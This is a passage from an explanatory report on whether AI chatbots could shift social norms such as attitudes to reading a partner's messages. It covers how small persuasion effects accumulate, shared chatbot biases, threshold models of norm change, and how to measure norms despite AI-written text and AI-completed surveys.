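In most of these experiments, a single conversation or message changed people only a little, and where researchers followed up, much of the change had often faded. Small changes can still affect a norm if they last long enough to add up, or if millions of users shift in the same direction. Users may also influence people who have never used a chatbot.

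### Repeated conversations with one person

Suppose that each month a user's conversations shift a belief by an amount s, and that a fraction r of any earlier change survives from one month to the next. After one month the belief has moved by s, after two months by s + rs, and after three by s + rs + r²s. Each added term is smaller than the one before, so the total approaches a limit:

total = s / (1 − r)

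At the limit, the change that fades each month equals the change that new conversations add. The table uses s = 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

| Fraction surviving each month (r) | Total after a year | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.975 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

If r is 0.4, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political opinions, the user's belief nearly stops changing after three months, and the total shift is too small for anyone to notice. If r is 0.95, the same conversations eventually shift it by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 66th. It would take almost four years for 90% of that shift to happen.

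Durability can therefore matter more than the number of conversations. Doubling the number of conversations would at most double the total, whereas raising r from 0.4 to 0.95 would multiply it by 12. How long a belief lasts probably depends on how often the person sees evidence against it, and people seldom see such evidence when the behaviour is as private as snooping.

A single follow-up after a month can't show how much will accumulate. Suppose 60% of each shift disappears within the month and the rest then fades by 5% a month. A follow-up would find 38% of the original effect, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but the accumulated shift would level off at about 0.17 instead of 0.033. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to contact participants again after six months or a year.

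The formula also assumes that the twentieth conversation has the same effect as the first, which is unlikely if the chatbot repeats itself. A user who thinks that hardly anyone snoops may be surprised to hear that a third of people in relationships have done it. Hearing it again adds little, and repetition shouldn't raise the user's estimate above a third. Suppose a message can shift a belief by at most 0.1 standard deviations, and each month's conversations close a fifth of the remaining gap. The first month still adds 0.02, but with r = 0.95 the total levels off at 0.08 instead of 0.4. A chatbot that kept finding new arguments might shift the belief further.

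### How many people ask

ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). Only 1.9% of the messages, or about 340 million a week, were about relationships and personal reflection. More than a quarter asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice.

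Chatbot use varies by age. In a Pew survey from early 2025, 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, compared with 58% of those under 30. The survey is more than a year old and use has grown since, but the age gap matters for norms because a chatbot could reach most of a 22-year-old's friends and hardly any of their grandparents' friends.

The average shift in a population includes people who never ask the AI anything. If half of all adults had the conversations in the r = 0.95 example and the other half were unaffected, the population would eventually shift by 0.2 standard deviations on average.

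### Which shifts cancel

That calculation assumes that all users move in the same direction. But a chatbot may tell one user that snooping is understandable and another that it is a betrayal, depending on how each describes the situation.

Suppose each conversation moves a user's belief up or down by about 0.2 standard deviations for reasons specific to that conversation, and also shifts every user's belief by 0.01 standard deviations in the same direction. In any single conversation, the specific effect is 20 times larger than the shared one. Averaged across a million users, the specific effects shrink to roughly 0.2 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.0002, while the shared effect stays at 0.01. The shared effect is then 50 times larger, although no individual user could have noticed it.

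A few companies supply most chatbots and train them on similar text, so the chatbots' small effects may add up instead of cancelling out. Science News reports a concern that many people using the same biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

#### A shared preference for what already exists

Wynes, Shah and Milardović, at the University of Waterloo, found that six chatbots shared a bias toward the status quo. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how they wrote two versions of each policy dilemma. In one version of a dilemma, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. In the other, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. They used 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, which gave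 28,800 replies.

The chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in replies, so a user who switched to a competitor would probably have met the same bias toward existing plans. Two newer models showed the same pattern. But the chatbots showed no strong sign of this bias when they suggested recipes or home heating, so it may not extend to every kind of advice.

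The study did not test social norms. If the bias applies to them, chatbots would mostly slow changes in norms. They would also preserve differences between places, since "keep doing what you do" means sharing passcodes among friends where couples already do so, and keeping phones private among friends where they don't.

Another common bias could cancel itself out. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which LLMs favored inaction more often than people did and tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A model with that tendency might answer "no" to both "Is it OK to read my partner's messages?" and "Is it wrong to read my partner's messages?" The bias would discourage some users and reassure others, and the net effect would depend on which wording is more common.

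#### Different companies, different directions

The evidence on whether chatbots push people in the same political direction is mixed. In a Washington Post test of six leading models, reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Even Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, leaned left more often than not, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* describes a Financial Times analysis using simulated users, which found that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts.

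The two tests gave different results for Grok and Gemini, perhaps because one examined the arguments in a reply and the other examined the direction of a whole conversation. If the Financial Times analysis is right, Grok would offset some of the other chatbots' influence, though how much depends on how many people use each one.

A norm can change even when chatbots' effects cancel on average. Norms depend on what people believe about their own reference group, so if one group of friends mostly uses Grok and another mostly uses ChatGPT, each group may shift in its own direction. Chatbots could also make people's views more alike without moving the average, so that fewer people know anyone with an unusual view. In the Financial Times analysis, all the chatbots tended to draw simulated users at either extreme towards the centre.

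### One document behind many conversations

Companies can also deliberately steer their chatbots in a common direction. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

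According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also adds defaults on following relevant social norms. These values conflict when a user wants to read a partner's messages. Faithfulness and human agency favour helping, or at least leaving the decision to the user, while care for the people affected favours the partner. How OpenAI balances them could influence replies to everyone who asks.

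If a model follows social norms by default, it matters whose norms it follows. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimate how much norms differ between societies and give stricter answers than the people surveyed. A model with these weaknesses could try to follow the default and still bring a slightly exaggerated version of one country's norms into conversations everywhere.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar warning in the new Spec against models that privately decide what a user really wants. But leaving decisions to users also affects norms, because a chatbot that helps with whatever it can may make many requests seem ordinary.

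The revision seems unlikely to cause a sudden change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in practice, but notes that the rules users can't override now put more emphasis on protecting private personal information, which could affect requests about a partner's phone.

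Microsoft published its own document in September 2026, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to do the same. It also says there is little independent guidance for writing such documents. If companies copy the same guidance, their documents could grow more alike, and so could their chatbots' advice on matters the guidance covers.

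### How a change spreads between people

People who change their minds may also change their friends' minds. Suppose chatbots directly shift the average belief in a group by d, and each person also shifts by a fraction m of the average change they see around them. The group's total change is then d / (1 − m), by the same arithmetic as before. With m = 0.5, the total is twice the direct effect. If people react against their friends' change, m is negative, and with m = −0.5 the total is a third smaller than the direct effect.

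This formula describes gradual influence, but norms sometimes change all at once. Threshold models are meant to explain why. They assume that each person will break with a norm once enough others have, and that the number required differs from person to person.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the best-known example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, and so on up to a person with a threshold of 99.

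1. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window.
2. One person is now rioting, so the person with threshold 1 joins.
3. Two are rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins.
4. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The crowd's average threshold barely changes, from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

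Suppose the behaviour is openly telling a partner that you expect to see their phone. In the second crowd, a chatbot that made one person slightly less hesitant could set off the whole cascade. In most crowds it would not, because thresholds are rarely spread so evenly. Take 100 people, of whom 10 would tell their partner this whatever others did, and 90 would do so only once 30 others had. If a chatbot persuades 19 of the 90 to do so regardless, 29 people do. If it persuades one more, everyone does. A researcher who studied only the first 19 would conclude that persuading a user changes only that user's behaviour.

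Norm change is hard to predict outside a laboratory because nobody has a list of people's thresholds. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports that a threshold model correctly predicted whether a norm would change in 96% of its experimental societies. Preferences in those societies changed gradually, and people had to weigh the benefit of breaking with the norm against the cost of not conforming. Participants who could set that cost themselves set it too high, so harmful norms persisted. Another threshold model, in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), suggests that the same intervention can tip a norm, do very little or cause a backlash, depending on people's preferences and on how costly the new behaviour is.

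Cascades also require people to see what others are doing, so secret snooping is unlikely to spread this way.

### When a quarter of the group never gives in

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a determined minority can overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both partners typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choice and their partner's.

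Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who were working for them and always used a different name. Where these people made up less than 25% of the group, only 6% of the others, on average, were using the new name at the end. Where they made up 25 to 31%, at least 72% of the others were using it at the end. In one pair of groups, a single extra person working for the researchers was enough to change the outcome.

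Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a committed minority of 25% can change the name that the other 75% use. In the model, people choose the name that their recent experience suggests will earn them the most. Players behaved as if they remembered about the last 12 rounds. With a minority of 25%, a player meets three of its members in 12 rounds on average, but about one player in 70 will by chance meet seven or more and have reason to switch. With a minority of 15%, only about one in 1,500 will. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a larger minority can start a process that sustains itself.

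Centola and colleagues emphasise that the 25% figure is not a general law. It changes with how much people remember, and people outside the experiment may be attached to the old behaviour. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) cites estimates from 3.5% to 40%. In the model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), a very small minority can be enough, depending on how readily people change their views and the size of the groups in which they meet.

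Some conventions are also harder to replace than others. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), populations of AI agents played a similar naming game, and it took a larger minority to overturn a name that the agents were already inclined to choose. One population abandoned a weak name without any minority. The study tested LLMs, but human groups may also find some names or habits more natural than others.

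A name for a face is also only a convention in Bicchieri's sense, so the result may not apply to a social norm such as the one against reading a partner's messages.

Chatbot users also differ from a committed minority. If 25% of a town has become slightly more tolerant of snooping after talking to a chatbot, those people will still waver, keep quiet or change their minds when a friend objects. The chatbot is more like the people Centola and colleagues hired, because it can keep giving the same answer for as long as people ask. But players had to match those people to earn money, and chatbot users are under no such pressure to agree. Its repeated answers would matter more where people use it to write to each other or settle disputes.

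### A simulation of good and bad reputations

People often decide whom to help based on reputation, so a chatbot that judges people's conduct might affect how much people cooperate. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) combines a measurement of LLMs with a simulation of people.

For the measurement, 21 LLMs were given 43,200 short descriptions in which one person helps or refuses to help another, for example with money or food. Each description stated whether the person in need had a good or bad reputation, and the LLM judged the potential helper "good" or "bad". Almost all the models judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse. Their judgments differed when the person in need had a bad reputation.

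In the simulation, 100 artificial people repeatedly met in pairs. One of each pair could help the other, who would gain five times what the helper gave up. Some always helped, some never did, and some helped only those with a good reputation. The simulated people tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. The researchers assumed that everyone consulted the same LLM and fully adopted its verdicts. The table shows how often the simulated people helped under four rules for judging others, when they all agreed about everyone's reputation.

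| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Rate of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Under shunning, anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread. Under stern-judging, people can refuse to help a cheat without damaging their own reputation. Most of the LLMs fell between image score and simple standing, which gave rates of 50 to 75%. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern-judging.

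The ranking in this simulation changed when people formed their own opinions of each other and did not share them. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which supported cooperation when everyone knew everyone's reputation, then led to almost none, because disagreements multiplied. If Ann thinks Ben is bad and refuses to help him, Cara, who thinks Ben is good, will now think badly of Ann. Rules close to image score did better because they ignore the reputation of the person in need.

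Pires and colleagues also instructed several LLMs to maximise cooperation. This pushed the models towards image score, which holds up better when opinions are private but leads to less helping than simple standing when they are shared. A company that gave its chatbot a worthy goal, such as more cooperation, might therefore get the opposite.

The judgments came from actual LLMs, though these are now old. The rates of helping come only from the simulation, and no experiment has shown that people adopt a chatbot's verdicts on each other as completely as the simulation assumes. Pires and colleagues say that future simulations should allow for several LLMs and unequal access. Some people would then judge by one rule and some by another, and their disagreements could matter as much as either rule.

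### Private replies and common knowledge

The main objection to the idea that chatbots can change norms is that people talk to them alone. A norm often changes when people know that others have received the same message and can expect them to act on it. Suppose ten friends all dislike sharing passcodes with their partners but do it because refusing seems rude. A chatbot tells each of them, correctly, that most people their age would rather not share. Each may still expect the others to be shocked by a refusal, since none knows that the others got the same reply. If one of them had read the reply aloud to the others at dinner, they would have common knowledge, and refusing would be much easier.

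Two studies of radio programmes support the objection. For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran a year-long experiment in Rwanda, where people commonly listen to the radio in groups. Some communities listened to a soap opera about prejudice and violence between two fictional communities, and others listened to one about health. The soap opera about prejudice changed listeners' behaviour and what they saw as the norm on subjects such as intermarriage and open dissent, but it did little to change their personal beliefs.

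A survey of opinions alone would have missed most of this effect. But both sets of communities listened in groups, so the experiment can't show that listening together caused it.

In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2019) tested a radio programme about violence against women in a rural town in Oaxaca, Mexico. Some residents heard it privately, while others knew that their neighbours were hearing it too. Arias found no evidence that the programme affected private listeners. Among people who knew that others were listening, it reduced both their own acceptance of violence and how much they thought others accepted it. This was one programme in one town, and the study could have missed a small effect on private listeners. Still, of all the evidence here, it bears most directly on what private conversations lack, which is the knowledge that others are hearing the same message.

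A chatbot's replies are even more private than a radio programme heard at home, because a radio listener knows that the station broadcasts the same words to everyone. Newsroom America reports that the revised Model Spec has new guidance on using past conversations and memories as context. As chatbots fit their replies more closely to each user, users have less reason to think that anyone else received the same reply.

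One reply to the objection is that private advice can change behaviour that other people see, and they may then revise their beliefs without knowing what caused it. In Riyadh, the men who saw the true figure could not assume that everyone else had seen it, yet more of them signed their wives up for the job-matching service. If a wife then goes out to work, the neighbours can see it. Similarly, if many users ask a chatbot how to respond to a partner who demands to see their phone, and more of them politely refuse, their partners and friends will notice more refusals. This works less well for behaviour that only makes sense if others do it too, since the first few people to try it may give up before anyone joins them.

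People may also learn that the people around them consult the same AI systems. Once friends start saying "I asked ChatGPT" about their relationships, each can guess roughly what the others heard, especially on questions where the answers hardly vary. For example, someone who asks whether it is fair to keep a phone locked, and gets a firm yes, may reasonably suppose that their partner would get the same answer if they asked. This guess is less certain than the shared knowledge of people listening to one radio together, but it might be enough to help shift a norm.

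## How to measure a change in a norm

A survey can show whether people have revised their beliefs about each other, but only if it includes questions about other people. Measuring the norm against reading a partner's messages takes at least five questions:

1. Have you read a partner's messages without permission in the past year?
2. Do you think it is wrong to do this?
3. Out of 100 people in your circle, how many do you think have done it in the past year?
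4. Out of the same 100, how many do you think would say it is wrong?
5. If you learned that most of them did it and saw nothing wrong with it, would you still hold back?

The answers cover behaviour, personal attitude, the perceived descriptive norm, the perceived injunctive norm, and whether the person's choice depends on other people. "Your circle" stands for the reference group, which researchers have to identify first. *Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia* used similar questions about latrines. Villagers thought of their family, friends and neighbours, then estimated how many in ten always used a latrine and how many thought people should.

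### What the answers mean

A common practice is not necessarily a social norm. Every family in a village might marry its daughters young because it can't afford to keep them at home, because the parents believe it is right, or because they think the neighbours expect it. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) distinguishes these cases by people's preferences and beliefs. The table applies the paper's categories to people who don't read a partner's messages.

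| Why the person holds back | Type of practice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing to gain, whatever others do or think | Rational response | A reason to snoop, or an easier way to do it |
| Thinks it is wrong, whatever others do or think | Moral rule | An argument that it is acceptable |
| Believes others hold back, and would stop if they did | Descriptive norm | Evidence that others snoop |
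| Believes others hold back and would disapprove of snooping | Social norm | Evidence that others snoop or no longer mind |

An agree-or-disagree question, such as whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages, can't show norm drift because it measures only personal attitudes. If 60% of adults agree in both 2026 and 2028, but their average guess about how many others agree falls from 60% to 45%, the question would show no change, even though many people would have lost a reason not to read a partner's messages.

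People's own attitudes and their beliefs about others can also change at different speeds. In *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* (2024), participants answered questions about both five times, on topics such as whether to play the piano through headphones. Their beliefs about others changed quickly, while their own attitudes changed slowly.

### Paying people to guess what others think

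People asked what others think may just give their own opinion. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, give them a reason not to:

1. Participants read about a situation and the actions someone could take in it.
2. They rate how socially appropriate each action is, for example from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate".
3. The researchers find the most common rating of each action.
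4. They pick an action at random and pay everyone whose rating of it matches the most common one.

Say the prize is $5 and the action is reading a partner's messages while the partner is in the shower. One participant privately considers this somewhat appropriate but expects most people to be stricter.

| Rating | Participant's estimate of the chance that it is the most common | Average payment for choosing it |
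|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 20% | $1.00 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 70% | $3.50 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 10% | $0.50 |
| Very appropriate | 0% | $0.00 |

This participant would lose $3 on average by giving a personal opinion. The method also seems to give fairly similar results regardless of who is answering. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) got stable ratings of how to share money from the people dividing it, the people receiving it and people with no stake in it.

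However, participants earn money for matching each other, not for being right about anyone's opinion. Plaß notes in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure* that it is therefore unclear whether they report what they think others believe or what they think others believe the norm to be. If everyone knows that a popular chatbot calls snooping a betrayal, participants might all choose the strictest rating because it is the obvious one to match.

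Bicchieri and Xiao introduced a two-step method in 2009 that avoids this. Participants first give their own opinion, without payment, and then earn money for correctly guessing what the others said. This measures both attitudes and perceived norms, and researchers can check the guesses against the real answers, as Bursztyn and colleagues did in Riyadh. Nothing rewards honesty in the first step, though. In *Measuring norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024) examined whether people give answers that make them look good. According to Plaß, they concluded that the method itself isn't prone to this bias. Their conclusion may not hold for a subject as embarrassing as snooping.

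The evidence is mixed but mostly suggests that people guess others' views more accurately when they are paid for correct answers. In Plaß's online experiment, people in the UK divided £2.50 with a stranger and guessed how appropriate others considered a fair split. Those who could earn money for a correct guess identified the majority view significantly more often. Plaß cites one earlier study that also found a gain and another that used the Krupka-Weber method and found no significant difference.

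Paying participants may have become riskier since then, because it gives them a reason to ask a chatbot. GPT-4.5 predicted average American ratings of everyday behaviour better than any individual participant did, so someone who wants the prize might do well to copy its answer. The researchers would then be measuring the chatbot's estimate instead of the participant's belief.

### Stories, lists and sanctions

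Question 5 is hard to answer because few people know how they would behave if their friends' views changed. Vignettes, short stories about an imaginary person, make it easier. In one example, Sam suspects a partner of cheating. In one version, most of Sam's friends have read a partner's messages and see nothing wrong with it. In the others, the friends do it but disapprove, don't do it but wouldn't mind, or neither do it nor approve. Researchers give each participant one version at random and ask how likely Sam is to look at the phone. If the answers differ only with what the friends do, participants are treating the practice as a descriptive norm. If approval matters too, it looks more like a social norm. Bicchieri and colleagues favour vignettes for studying harmful practices because vignettes work much like an experiment and are feasible where a real one would not be. However, the answers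 show what participants expect of Sam, which may differ from what they expect of themselves.

People may not admit to snooping when they answer question 1. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing whether they have done it. Half the participants see four harmless statements, such as "I have been late for work", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have read a partner's messages without permission". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 suggests that about 30% of people have snooped.

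People may become more willing to admit to snooping as it becomes more acceptable, so reported snooping could rise between surveys even if actual snooping didn't. A list experiment in each survey could separate the two, but the harmless statements on the list add a lot of random variation. With 1,000 people in each half and typical answers, an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 2 points for asking all 2,000 directly.

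A norm also depends on what people do to those who break it. Researchers can ask participants how they responded the last time a friend admitted to snooping, such as whether they laughed, criticised the friend or told someone else. In a laboratory, they can see whether participants give up money to punish an unfair player. The share of known violations that somebody objects to is a better measure than the number of sanctions alone, because a strong norm may produce few sanctions if people rarely break it.

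### The same people or new people

A panel survey follows the same people over time, as Tankard and Paluck did in their five-wave study of a court ruling, so it can show who changed. If approval of snooping rises from 40% to 42%, a panel could show whether 2% of people came to approve and no one else changed, or 12% came to approve and 10% stopped. But people drop out, and those who stay may start paying attention to a subject because researchers keep asking about it.

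Repeated cross-sections put the same questions to a new sample each time. They avoid both problems and include young adults and new arrivals, who change the population's norms even if nobody changes their mind. They can't show which individuals changed, so a researcher would need a panel to find out whether heavy chatbot users changed first.

Both designs need stable wording, and the surrounding questions should stay the same. When Plaß asked about an unfair split as well as a fair one, participants expected more people to share fairly. A team that added a question to its second survey could mistake such an effect for a change in the norm.

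#### A revival that didn't happen

The people who answer a survey can also change from one round to the next. Surveys by the polling company YouGov seemed to show that the share of people in England and Wales who attended church at least monthly rose from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, with a marked rise among the young. YouGov surveyed 19,101 people the first time and 13,146 the second, according to Lamb at CNN. By a simple calculation, samples that large would almost never produce a 4-point difference by chance.

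The problem was fraudulent respondents, who shifted the key result by a few points, according to YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*. They were concentrated in the groups the survey emphasised, because fraudsters pose as people who are hard to find in order to receive more paid surveys. NatCen's *No revival in sight* describes a survey of households selected at random from a list of addresses. It found that weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025, with no revival among the young. The wording stayed the same, but the survey moved from home visits to mostly online answers in 2020, and people may claim to attend more often when an interviewer is there in person. That could explain part of the fall, but not the lack of a revival after 2020.

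### How many people to ask

Small changes need large surveys. The number of people required in each of two separate random samples is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 40% to 42%:

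n = 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2436) / 0.0004 ≈ 9,500

| Rise to detect | People needed in each wave |
|---|---|
| 40% to 41% | 38,000 |
| 40% to 42% | 9,500 |
| 40% to 44% | 2,400 |
| 40% to 50% | 380 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many respondents. NatCen's survey, which is large by academic standards, had 4,468 respondents in 2025. Two waves of that size could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points. Among the 976 respondents under 35, the age group with the highest chatbot use, the change would have to be about 6 points.

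A panel needs fewer people because comparing each person's answer with their own earlier one removes much of the variation. If answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.6, about 3,800 people could be enough to detect the rise from 40% to 42%. A list experiment would need around 160,000 people per wave, so it is useful for checking how honestly people answer but impractical for tracking small changes.

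None of these numbers accounts for unsuitable respondents, such as people who agree with every statement regardless of its content. If such people made up 3.3% of the second wave and none of the first, measured agreement would rise from 40% to 42% without anyone changing their mind. A bigger sample would only make researchers more confident in the false result.

### Twenty years of everyday norms

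*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) offers a useful model. It reports how people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations, such as flirting at work. Eriksson and colleagues later used these ratings to test LLMs. For 12 of the behaviours, the paper compares the ratings with those from a 2000 to 2003 survey that used the same situations and a six-point scale. The table shows some of the changes across 22 societies.

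| Behaviour | Average change in appropriateness | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Swearing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Permissiveness rose by only 0.03 points overall, but the pattern was very similar across societies. Norms became stricter for behaviour people consider inconsiderate or vulgar.

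These figures give a rough idea of the normal speed of change. Even the rating for crying rose by only about 0.025 points a year, so a shift of 0.1 points in one year would be unusually fast. The new answers date from July 2023 to May 2024, early in the spread of chatbots, so they are a reasonable baseline for later surveys. But with data from only two points in time, nobody can tell whether the change was steady or happened mostly in the last few years.

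The study has other gaps. Its participants were mostly students, and they reported what they themselves considered appropriate, so the averages estimate the real injunctive norm but not what people believe others consider appropriate. The analysis also leaves out gossip, confrontation and ostracism, and the list of behaviours didn't include snooping. Repeating the study with the added question "How would most people here rate this?" would be much more informative about norm drift.

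### When AI writes the evidence

Researchers can easily collect millions of online posts going back years, but these record what people say rather than what they expect of each other. Someone who writes that everyone checks their partner's phone may be excusing their own behavior, and people who would be appalled may never post. A sudden rise in such posts could mean that the norm against it is weakening, or that people are arguing about it more because they still care.

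AI now writes some of this text. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language pages. In July 2026, 10% of pages, and more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release, showed significant signs of being written or heavily edited by AI. In samples from 2026, the rate was around 10% on .com sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

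The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the increase. The detector can't distinguish a sincere opinion that someone polished with AI from thousands of pages that a website published without anyone thinking about them. These figures also don't measure how much AI text is in the forums where people discuss their relationships. Still, a researcher who counts pages calling snooping normal could be measuring what language models tend to write.

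#### AI in survey answers

Surveys have a similar problem. A human participant may paste in a chatbot's answer, or an AI agent (a program that can operate a web browser by itself) may complete the whole survey.

Pasting answers into online surveys is common on some platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in summer 2025 and recorded keystrokes and pasting. They suspected that under 10% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had AI help with written answers, but they could not confirm individual cases. They detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but led to worse answers.

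Estimates of the share of online survey respondents who are AI agents conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, put the share at 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where it was 11 to 16%. Even there, the suspicious answers looked more like those of older, cruder bots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6 to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

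Both could be partly right. People rushing through a survey at home may fail such tests more often than people in a room with a researcher, which would inflate the higher figures. The lower figures come from a detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed surveys in a trial. But Prolific built the tool and funded the study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it.

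Careless and dishonest humans may be the bigger problem for now, and they are hard to screen out. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three screening methods in a survey of 11,114 American adults: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching names to voter records. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method solved the problem reliably. Matching to voter records made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents.

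Answers copied from a chatbot are a particular danger in surveys about norms, because they could look exactly like the effect researchers are trying to find. Suppose people believe, on average, that 50 in 100 adults disapprove of snooping, while a popular chatbot estimates 70. If the share of answers copied from the chatbot rose from 2% to 12% between two surveys, the average answer would rise from 50.4 to 52.4. Researchers might conclude that chatbots had strengthened the norm, even though people's beliefs had not changed. Interviewing a random part of each sample in person would help to reveal this, since the interviewer can see who is answering.

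## How to tell whether AI caused the change

Suppose surveys in 2028 show that young adults expect fewer of their friends to object to snooping than they did in 2026, and that this expectation has changed most among daily chatbot users. Chatbots may have caused the change, but the norm might have weakened without them, daily users might have differed from other people to begin with, or chatbots might have been repeating a change people had already made.

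### What can look like an AI effect

Norms change without chatbots, as the twenty-year comparison of everyday norms suggests. If young adults' average guess about how many friends would object had been falling by a point a year since 2018, a two-point fall between 2026 and 2028 would only continue the trend. A researcher who compared only the 2026 and 2028 surveys would wrongly credit the whole fall to AI.

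Comparing heavy users with light users avoids this mistake because both groups live through the same years, but the groups may differ in other ways. For example, someone who suspects a partner may ask a chatbot for advice more often and may already think that snooping is common. Following the same people over time removes the effects of lasting differences between them, but not the effects of events between surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and later invited them to a second survey. It links sustained use for companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But a breakup between the two surveys could also lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

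People who choose AI may also respond to it differently. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which participants first said whether they would take personal issues to an AI or a human, then talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The benefit depended on choice, although preferences shifted even among people who had not chosen AI. An estimate based on volunteers may therefore be wrong for everyone else.

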